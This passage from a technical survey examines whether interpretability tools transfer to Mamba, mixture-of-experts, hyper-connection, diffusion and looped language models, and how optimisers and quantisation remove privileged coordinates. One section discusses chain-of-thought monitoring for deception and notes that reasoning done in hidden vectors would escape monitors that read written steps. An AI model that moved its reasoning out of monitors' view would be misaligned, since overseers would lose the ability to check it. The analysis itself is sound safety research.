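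They ignored how strongly a feature responds and recorded only whether it is active at all. For a Mamba feature $m$ and a Pythia feature $p$, they calculated the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(m,p) = \frac{\text{tokens on which both are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}},$$

and kept the highest value for each Mamba feature. A value of 1 would mean that the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. They called a feature "aligned" if its best value was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features passed.

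But the highest similarity for any feature was 0.41, and the lowest was 0.23. Even in the best-matched pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where either was. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the other's tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing this range, and with a cut-off of 0.42, none of the features would have counted as aligned. They say the categories describe the data and are not absolute standards.

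It is also unclear whether 0.35 is better than chance. Suppose that two unrelated features are active on fractions $p$ and $q$ of all tokens. Their expected similarity is roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, their expected similarity by chance is 0.005, so a similarity of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a real match. But chance alone would produce 0.35 if each were active on 52% of tokens, and the same score would then not be evidence of a match. SAE features are supposed to be rarely active, but Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often theirs are, and they had no random baseline. They suggest that future work should build one from random pairs.

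The narrow range of scores is also suspicious. If both models have a feature for opening brackets, the two features should be active on nearly the same tokens and score close to 1. Wang and colleagues found many such pairs, but Nagaraj and colleagues found none, possibly because they counted any activation above zero. They did not test this explanation.

The Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features and the Mamba dictionary had 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more candidates for a match. A small dictionary can also combine unrelated things in one feature, which weakens the paper's other suggestion, that Mamba's fixed-size state makes it group miscellaneous formatting together. The main example is a single Mamba feature that responds to timestamps, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues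 treat the fixed-size state explanation as a hypothesis. They also conclude that circuit analysis and steering should transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity", although they tried neither.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests a weaker version of the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. In this version, two models may have different features but arrange them in similar ways, so that one arrangement roughly matches the other after a rotation. Lan and colleagues paired features by correlation, measured how similar the arrangements were, and then shuffled the pairs many times to find the score expected by chance. In the middle layers, the real pairs scored well above the shuffled ones. If this held across architectures, researchers might be able to translate a steering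 vector from one model into another. But the paper compares only transformers. It also excludes pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common. This filtering raised the scores considerably, so the result describes features that already match well.

### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

Two models can behave alike and still work differently inside. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a model should answer "Italy" with "Rome". Earlier researchers had found that in transformers, a few attention heads carry a function vector, a summary of the task that can be added to a different prompt to make the model perform it.

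Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for such heads in transformers, in Mamba and Mamba-2, and in two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. In state-space layers, they treated the parallel parts as attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with ten correct examples, inserted this average into runs where the examples had been shuffled, and ranked the heads by how far the right answer recovered. To test the ranking, they added the top heads' averages to prompts without examples and, separately, replaced those heads' outputs with an uninformative average.

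Adding the function vectors improved answers in the transformers and in Mamba, at least on tasks that only require recalling a fact or a word. It did little in Mamba-2, but disabling the top heads hurt Mamba-2 about as much as the other models, so those heads do something useful, but not what the top heads do in a transformer. In both hybrids, the important heads were mostly in the attention layers. Adding vectors in the Mamba layers helped only slightly on recall tasks and worsened answers on tasks that depend on understanding a passage, such as sentiment analysis.

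Architecture may not be the only cause of these measured differences. Mamba's layers aren't divided into heads, so Wang, Tse and Zhu counted each whole layer as one head, whereas Mamba-2 has many smaller heads per layer. Intervening on one "head" is therefore a much larger intervention in Mamba. Mamba also had too few heads for the top 2% to include even one. They suspect that Mamba-2's heads may be too small to hold a whole task. The models also learned from different data, and even the two transformers, Llama and Qwen, differed somewhat from each other. Still, function vectors carried over to Mamba but largely failed in its direct successor, so findings from one state-space model may not hold for the next.

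Mohan and colleagues report a sharper contrast in one paragraph of an appendix, where they compare circuits in Mamba and a transformer. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. They also give an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57 and say that only 5% of features are transferable. They conclude that similar-looking features often encode different information. This would be a serious problem for feature matching, because a correlation shows only that two features respond to the same tokens, not that they affect the output in the same way.

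These numbers are weak evidence. The paragraph doesn't explain how to calculate any of them. The transformer was a GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on a much larger and more varied collection, so the data could explain some of the gap. What Mohan and colleagues call an SAE also compresses 768 numbers into 230, whereas the SAEs in the other studies expand their inputs into thousands of features.

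A second comparison in the same paper has a similar weakness. When Mohan and colleagues removed subspaces they had linked to factual knowledge, Mamba became worse at predicting all nine kinds of fact they tested, while the transformer became better at seven of them. They take this as a sign that Mamba's knowledge is concentrated in fewer places. But the transformer's improvement may mean that the method missed where the transformer stores its knowledge.

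### Do SAEs find real features?

Most of these comparisons assume that SAE features reflect something in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested that assumption in two ways.

The first test used artificial activations, each the sum of a few vectors from a list of 3,200, so the true features were known exactly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%.

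They then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions that were partly random. One version had a decoder fixed at random directions, so it could not learn what its features stood for. Another had a random encoder, so the tokens that activated each feature were largely random. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The third version scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on how easily a language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72). It did slightly better at making targeted edits to facts (0.73 against 0.72).

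The third version is not very random, though, because its encoder learned freely and 37 degrees gives a direction considerable room to move. The stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests. With a fully random decoder, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6, and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So ordinary SAEs do learn something, but the usual scores are poor evidence of what they learn. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those scores, not of SAEs in general.

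They did not test whether random features match across models, but their results affect how to interpret the comparisons above. If SAEs mainly recover common features, matching studies mostly compare the features that two language models are most likely to share. Rare features, where architectures might differ more, would barely affect the average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. SAE noise is also less of a problem for their design than for Nagaraj and colleagues', because it should affect the second Pythia as well as Mamba. But if the method mostly picks up patterns in the text, it would give both models similar scores even if they work differently.

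Researchers could check this by repeating the match with partly random SAEs on both models, and again with untrained models. If these controls also reached correlations around 0.7, the 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba would be weak evidence about what the models learned in training. The induction result does not depend on this check, because Wang and colleagues patched Mamba's own internal values, not SAE features.

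## Which other design changes break the tools' assumptions?

Mamba was a mild test because it kept the residual stream. Other designs change more. Some send each token through different parts of the network, some replace the single residual stream with several, some generate many tokens at once, and some run the same layers repeatedly. Most of them still contain attention heads and MLP layers, so the tools often run without errors, and it takes care to notice that the results no longer mean what they did on standard transformers.

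### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i(h)$ is the weight that the router gives it, the layer adds

$$\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

to the residual stream. The other experts don't run for that token, so a model can have many more weights without more computation per token. Many current language models use this design, with anything from 8 to 256 or more experts in a layer.

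The stream is intact, so probes and lenses need no changes. Circuit analysis is harder, because it looks for one set of parts that does a job, and here the parts vary from token to token. A router that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 options in each layer, so a model with 30 such layers has more than $10^{43}$ possible paths. Patching is also harder to interpret, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, overwriting an activation can change which experts the later layers pick. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether the model used the patched value directly or whether the value sent the token to different experts. One remedy would be to repeat the patch while keeping the router's choices from the original run, and compare the two effects.

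Most of the evidence suggests that experts don't have recognisable specialities, such as French or computer code, which would have made them easier to interpret. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that when different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped no more than on different questions (about 60% in both cases). Deeper layers used nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs. A router is a linear map that sends similar vectors to similar experts, so explaining its choices is at least as hard as explaining the vectors. *RouterInterp* (2026) also finds that experts take part in several unrelated kinds of work. Other researchers had found experts that respond mainly to one language, but those experts may also do other work.

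The neurons inside the experts are easier to interpret than those in ordinary MLP layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that they respond to fewer unrelated things, and that the gap widens as the router picks a smaller share of the experts. Developers can also build a more readable router. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with very small experts and a router that compares vectors by angle. Multiplying each expert's output by the unembedding matrix showed which words it promotes, and 15% of the experts clearly specialized in categories such as time, geography and finance.

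### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with $n$ parallel streams. The state $x_\ell$ is then a table with one row per stream, and each layer updates it by

$$x_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}}\, x_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}\, x_\ell).$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into a single input vector for the layer, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. An ordinary transformer has one stream ($n = 1$), and all three matrices are the number 1.

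*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream. With four streams, it is unclear which vector a logit lens should decode or where a researcher should add a steering vector.

A newer version of the design makes this less of a problem. *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, keeps training stable by requiring that $H_{\text{res}}$ has no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sums to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. If $\bar{x}_\ell$ is the sum of the streams and $c_\ell$ is the sum of the entries in $H_{\text{post}}$, then

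$$\bar{x}_{\ell+1} = \bar{x}_\ell + c_\ell\, F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}\, x_\ell).$$

The total is therefore an ordinary additive stream, and a researcher could split it into each layer's contributions in the usual way. But this would miss anything the model stores as a difference between streams. If one stream holds a vector and another holds its negative, the two cancel in the total, even though a later layer can still read either one through $H_{\text{pre}}$. The original hyper-connections didn't have this constraint, so mixing could change even the total.

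Peng and colleagues studied the streams separately. They trained a model with 781 million weights and four streams, set two streams to zero at some layer, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. Then they restored one of the two and calculated how much of the damage this undid. Streams 0 and 2 were close to interchangeable, since restoring either one undid 75–81% of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 also had fairly similar contents, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, so similar activations were again a poor guide to what the model uses.

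During these tests, Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices at their values from the untouched run so that changes in the mixing would not affect the measurement. The results are still preliminary, because zeroing a stream can disrupt the output for unrelated reasons. They also could not run the standard fact-tracing experiment, because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that the model had learned the answer. Later designs may give the streams clearer roles. For example, *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives.

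### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, but a diffusion language model works on the whole reply at once. In the common version, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until it has filled every position. The network can be an ordinary transformer, so each pass still has a residual stream to read and attention heads to patch.

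Many interpretability studies measure a model's prediction of the next token, but a diffusion model has no single next token. In the example about capitals, the researcher patched a component and checked whether the next word shifted from Paris towards Rome. A diffusion model might fill in "Paris" on its second pass or its ninth, before or after the words around it. The researcher therefore has to choose a pass as well as a layer and a position, because a patch that has no effect on one pass may have an effect on the next. A full explanation would also have to cover why the model filled in that position when it did, which doesn't need explaining in a model that writes from left to right.

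Researchers have only begun to study how diffusion language models work internally. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to them, and other studies have examined their attention patterns, but Barez and colleagues judge that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of them.

### Looped models

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding weights. Researchers have released such models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights. In carry loops, such as Ouro, the model takes in the prompt once and then works only on its own state. In re-read loops, such as Huginn, the model starts from random noise and receives the prompt again on every pass.

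Looping can break the additive stream. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write one pass of a re-read loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the embedded prompt and $R$ is everything nonlinear. If $A$ left $h_t$ unchanged, the state would carry everything forward, as an ordinary residual stream does. In three transformers that other researchers had converted into loops, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ had a size of about 0.5, so the direct trace of what the model wrote on one pass roughly halves on the next. After eight more passes, less than 1% would be left. This equation doesn't cover Huginn and Ouro, which rescale the stream itself as they go, but rescaling also means that the final vector is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs.

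#### The logit lens on Huginn

Huginn has eight blocks with their own weights. Two run at the start, four (R1 to R4) form the loop, and two more, the coda, run at the end. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the loop 16 times, so each token went through $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ blocks. "Layer 40" is now ambiguous. The fortieth step is R2 on its tenth pass, and it has the same weights as R2 on the other fifteen. Blayney and colleagues call each such step a virtual layer. To say where a lens reading comes from, a researcher has to give both the pass $r$ and the block $k$:

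$$\text{logits}_{r,k} = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_{r,k}).$$

$\mathrm{Norm}$ is a rescaling step that Huginn applies before unembedding.

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) * 2 and told it to answer immediately. They decoded the state after every block with the logit lens, and again with a "coda lens", which sends the state through the two coda blocks first. These are some of the top tokens they found:

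| State read | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 5, 3, 1, "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| After R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same vector decodes to digits or to nonsense depending on the lens. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output has to be usable by both R1 on the next pass and the coda after the last pass. In a plot of the ordinary logit lens over all 68 steps, the answer would appear to vanish and return sixteen times, but this would be an artifact of the lens.

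In a looped model, the logit lens is much more reliable at the end of a pass. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read eight looped models at that point, using each model's own output path. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens decodes a middle layer with an output matrix that never received that layer's output directly in training. In a looped model, every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass, so the reading is what the model would have predicted if it had stopped after that pass.

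In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens had reached their final value after the first pass. Most of the later change in the output probabilities strengthened that choice. In Huginn, 33% had settled after one pass, and it took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. Harder maths problems made almost no difference. However, many tokens in an answer are easy to guess from the words before them, so these averages could hide a few tokens that need more passes.

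#### What the reading leaves out

Even a reliable reading of the model's current best guess doesn't show how the model reached it. For a problem like 2*3+1, a model that worked in steps should first favour 6 and later 7. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern on 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, and found that the intermediate and final answers rose together in the early passes, with the final answer ahead. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but note it could exist in a form their lenses can't detect.

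A lens also misses whatever the output path throws away. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, study the length of the state vector. $\mathrm{Norm}$ divides the length out, so $h$ and $10h$ give identical readings. But in the models they trained, the next pass starts from the full vector:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + G(\mathrm{Norm}(h_t)),$$

where $G$ is the rest of the block. The longer $h_t$ is, the less the addition can turn it. They trained small looped models (44 and 129 million weights) to predict the next token after every pass, and the vectors still grew to average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000. When they left out the rescaling before the output, so that training could "see" the length, it stayed below 100.

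Resetting each vector to its length after the first pass barely changed the error, so the hidden quantity did little harm to the predictions here. But in the models with very long vectors, the later passes did almost nothing. A lens would show these models' predictions settling early, and a researcher could mistake this for a sign that the question was easy.

The Jacobian lens, which relies on average derivatives, also works poorly on looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues report that when Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid tried it in 2026, it failed at the boundaries between passes in Ouro and worked for only about two passes in Huginn.

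#### Heads and patches in a loop

Olszowiec and colleagues found that heads kept the same roles from pass to pass in the looped models they tested, which makes circuit analysis much easier than if the roles changed. A head's attention statistics changed between passes by at most 0.44 of the typical difference between two heads, and by only 0.02 in the steadiest model. Blayney and colleagues offer a reason. In three of the four models they studied, the state settles into a repeating cycle, so each block keeps receiving nearly the same input and its attention patterns stop changing. In the fourth, Ouro, the state drifts instead. Heads may not keep their roles in new designs, because the measurements cover only the last layer of each loop and an earlier study found that heads change roles in looped vision models.

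Patching needs more caution. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state. In carry loops, noise four times the size of the state wiped out the prompt, and the models produced broken or unrelated text. In re-read loops, noise fifty times the size of the state made little difference, because those models had learned to reach an answer from any random start. A patch early in a re-read loop might therefore have no effect because later passes repair the state, even if the model normally uses the patched value.

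### Reasoning that is never written down

Today's reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can check this text for signs of deception without examining the network's internals, whatever its architecture. If an AI system designed a network that no existing tool fitted, the written reasoning might be the only thing people could read at first.

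Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since it doesn't always match what the model computed. But a monitor that reads it can't check reasoning the model never writes down, a point for which Olszowiec and colleagues cite *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025). That paper's subtitle calls monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity".

Some models are designed to reason without writing out every step. A normal model turns its final vector into a word and looks up that word's vector as its next input. Coconut and CODI skip the word and feed the final vector back in. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes how a special token switches them into this mode for a fixed number of steps. Coconut's training starts from written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, until none are left.

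Researchers can still read the activations at these hidden steps, but they may not find much. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that changing Coconut's hidden steps had little effect on its later reasoning, and concludes that the steps mostly act as placeholders. If that's right, a lens could work properly and still return nonsense at these steps, because the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

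Loops have not replaced written reasoning in Ouro or Huginn. The versions of Ouro trained for reasoning wrote out their steps in 98–100% of normal runs. On a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved about 25% when it wrote out its reasoning (by the stricter of two scoring rules) and never more than 5% when it didn't, even with 256 passes. But Huginn is a small model from 2025, and developers build loops so that models can do more without writing. If they succeed, researchers will have to rely more on activations, and the tools for reading activations are less dependable in looped models.

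### Ranking the changes

The tools need readable activations, an additive residual stream, named parts and a known algebraic form. The table orders the designs by how many of these they disturb.

| Design | Readable activations | Additive stream | Named parts | Known algebra | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped models | Kept | Often lost | Kept, but each runs many times | Needs a new derivation | Possibly some written reasoning |
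| Several streams | Kept | Survives as a total in the constrained version | Kept | Needs a new derivation | None |
| Mixture-of-experts | Kept | Kept | Experts vary by token | Kept for attention | None |
| Diffusion, with a transformer inside | Kept | Kept within a pass | Kept | Kept within a pass | The single next token |
| Hidden states fed back as input | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Written reasoning |

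Looped models come first because they disrupt both the residual stream and the algebra used to analyze weights, and also make it unclear which pass through a repeated part a finding refers to. Hyper-connections disrupt the same two requirements, but the constrained version keeps a total that researchers can still split into its parts. MoE layers mainly affect the search for circuits. They have little effect on the algebra, because analyzing weights alone already couldn't handle ordinary MLP layers.

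The last two designs leave all four requirements intact, but they cause more trouble than that suggests. Diffusion models lack the outcome that most patching and circuit studies measure, and they have the least interpretability research of the five designs. Every tool can still run on a model that feeds hidden states back, but this may be the most damaging change in the table for catching deception, because it removes evidence that people could read without any interpretability tools.

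## Would efficient designs remove the coordinates that researchers read?

An activation vector is a list of numbers, and some interpretability work reads those numbers one at a time. A researcher might pick one neuron in an MLP layer, collect the text that activates it most strongly, and find that most of the text is about state capitals. This method relies on a privileged basis, which is a coordinate system that the architecture or training singles out, so that individual coordinates may carry meaning. Without one, a single coordinate is no more likely to mean something than a random direction.

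Engineers who want models to run efficiently have a reason to make the coordinates more alike. An AI system that designed networks for efficiency might also make them more alike.

### Rotating a network

In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every layer reads it through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Take an MLP layer with matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and a nonlinear function $\varphi$:

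$$h_{\text{next}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}} h).$$

Now choose any rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$. Replace each matrix that writes to the stream by $R W_{\text{out}}$ and each matrix that reads from it by $W_{\text{in}} R^\top$, and rotate the starting vectors too. The stream then holds $Rh$ instead of $h$, and the layer computes

$$Rh + R W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}} R^\top R h) = R\,h_{\text{next}}.$$

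The two rotations cancel before they reach $\varphi$, so the neurons receive the same inputs as before. The unembedding matrix $W_U R^\top$ also undoes the rotation, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of all the old ones. Since both versions compute the same function, nothing in the architecture makes the old coordinates more meaningful than the new ones.

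This argument holds only if rotating a vector before normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. RMSNorm, the common version, first divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. That step does depend on the choice of coordinates, so engineers fold the scales into the next weight matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so they have to fold that step into the weights as well.

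MLP neurons are different because $\varphi$ acts on each of them separately. ReLU, a simple choice of $\varphi$, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns $(3, -1)$ into $(3, 0)$. If we first rotate $(3, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get about $(2.83, 1.41)$. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives $(3, -1)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. The function therefore depends on the neurons' coordinates. The channels of a Mamba layer are privileged for the same reason, since a SiLU acts on each one after the short convolution.

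### Large values where theory predicts none

Trained transformers don't quite fit this theory. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a transformer with 200 million weights. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them produced outliers, which they defined as values above 6 in size. To avoid depending on this threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest:

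$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Here $x$ ranges over the coordinates of one activation vector, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like samples from a bell curve, and so do the coordinates of a sum of many such directions. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, so a higher average suggests a privileged basis, though a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

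The researchers first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, so they trained a model with a version that treats all coordinates alike. It performed just as well, and its outliers were at least as extreme. Another possible cause was rounding in computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model changed its error by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random seeds.

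They then trained two models with rotations built in. In one, every layer read the stream through the same fixed random rotation and wrote back through its inverse. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the first model's layers shared, but only slight traces remained in the second model, whose layers had no coordinates in common. Transformers therefore don't need a privileged basis in the stream, but something in training creates one when all the layers use the same coordinates.

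By elimination, they provisionally blamed Adam, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights, training and rotating back gives the same model as training without the rotation. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, using a running record of that weight's gradients, so the result depends on the coordinates.

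Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus followed up in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They call this conclusive. It is good evidence for that model, but the model is very small. SGD also needed about 16 times as many steps, which shows why developers don't simply switch to it.

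Adam isn't the whole explanation either. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, kept Adam but removed the normalisation layers, making other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, this lowered their version of kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude. They also derived an identity that helps to explain where outliers come from. If $X$ is a table of activations with $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, then

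$$n^2 d \cdot \mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha, \beta} (X X^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

When the network represents different inputs similarly, the right side is large, so the left side must be large too, either because a few coordinates are very large or because many coordinates vary together. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses this identity to argue that Adam pushes networks towards having a few very large coordinates, because adjusting each weight separately builds up correlations between coordinates inefficiently.

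### Why engineers rotate the outliers away

Developers save memory and time by quantising models, which means storing weights and activations with fewer bits. The simplest 4-bit scheme rounds each number to one of 15 evenly spaced levels and sets the spacing by the largest value. Suppose one coordinate is 20 and the rest are between $-1$ and $1$. The levels are then $20/7 \approx 2.9$ apart, and all the other coordinates round to zero. A rotation that spreads the outlier over 4,096 coordinates adds only about $20/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.3$ to each, so the levels can be much closer together.

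*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied the cancelling rotations from the argument above to finished models. Its 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the model's accuracy on standard tasks, processed prompts up to 3.3 times faster and used 3.9 times less memory when generating text. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which credits the 2023 outlier experiments as an inspiration, measured the effect on the activations. In many layers of Llama 2 7B, kurtosis fell from over 200 to about 3. Accuracy differed by 13 points between the best and worst of 100 random rotations, so Liu and colleagues trained the rotation as well. This brought the 4-bit model to 64.0 points, against 66.9 at full precision. *Activation Denoising* (2026) still applies QuaRot's version of rotation by default when it quantises weights to 3 or 4 bits.

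Interpretability researchers lose very little when someone rotates a finished model. If they know the rotation matrix $R$, they can multiply by $R^\top$ to recover the original coordinates.

Even the MLP neurons remain readable. *SmoothRot* (2025) reports that the most extreme outliers, often above 1,000, are mainly in the neurons' outputs, so engineers want to rotate those outputs too. But they have to do it after the nonlinearity, for the reason in the ReLU example. QuaRot lets the neurons compute their values as usual, then rotates those values just before the layer's second matrix, so researchers can read them before the rotation.

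### Training without outliers

Developers can also train a model so that outliers never form, in which case there is no original version to recover. The best-known way is to use Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If the accumulated gradient is $M = U \Sigma V^\top$ (its singular value decomposition), Muon's step is approximately $U V^\top$. Rotating the gradient to $RM$ rotates the step to $R U V^\top$, so Muon has no preferred coordinates. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, so one coordinate-dependent influence on the stream remains.

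In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with a single-scale normalisation layer and an extra learned matrix after the embeddings. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit quantisation, it averaged 35.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes added only 2% in training overhead.

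Muon would probably spread even if nobody cared about outliers. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that it is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the usual form of Adam. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, was trained with a variant of Muon.

Whether Muon alone makes models easy to quantise is less clear. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that Park and colleagues also changed the architecture, so their result doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues isolated that effect by training models with different optimisers to the same loss. They then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion weights, the Muon model scored 47.75, far below the AdamW model's 62.51. The model trained with Shampoo, another optimiser that doesn't treat each weight separately, scored highest, at 63.88.

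Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers by comparing the largest coordinate with the median one. By this measure, models trained with Muon consistently had the mildest outliers and those trained with Shampoo the most extreme. The researchers explain that such measures describe the error in one layer but not how errors build up across the network. In fine-tuning, Muon's effect on outliers is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon on four of eight tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and a near tie on the other two.

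Developers who want efficient models therefore don't have to eliminate special coordinates. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that do much of their arithmetic in 4 bits during training. The outliers moved from one coordinate to another early in training, but later settled into a small set of "hot channels". Dong and colleagues kept these channels and corrected their rounding errors, which reduced the gap in loss relative to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

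That model used gated linear attention, a more efficient variant of standard attention that, like Mamba, carries a fixed-size state. Its outliers were generally milder than those of a comparable transformer, but the part that controls how much of the state to keep produced values as large as 350. An efficient architecture can therefore create new special coordinates even as it removes others.

### Which tools depend on the basis

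Most of the tools work equally well in any rotated basis. If a linear probe scores an activation $h$ by $w \cdot h$, then after a rotation $R$ the probe $Rw$ gives the same scores, because $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$. Rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder leaves both terms of its training loss unchanged. Steering vectors, learned subspaces and patches of the whole vector also work when rotated in the same way, and the logit lens still works because the rotated unembedding matrix cancels the rotation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) assumed there was little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its coordinates, which is partly why researchers began to learn features instead of reading them from coordinates.

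There is also some evidence that probes could do better on models trained with Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), linear classifiers trained on the features of pretrained models transferred to new tasks better when the models were trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Milder outliers might also help SAEs. If an SAE makes the same relative error on every coordinate, a coordinate 20 times larger than another adds 400 times as much to the squared error, so training may concentrate on the largest coordinates at the expense of the rest.

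Researchers who read or patch single coordinates of the residual stream would lose something, but probably not much. A coordinate with large values may not represent anything a person can interpret, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah left open what the outliers represent. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that SAE features align with the outlier coordinates, but give no details.

### Circuits made of neurons

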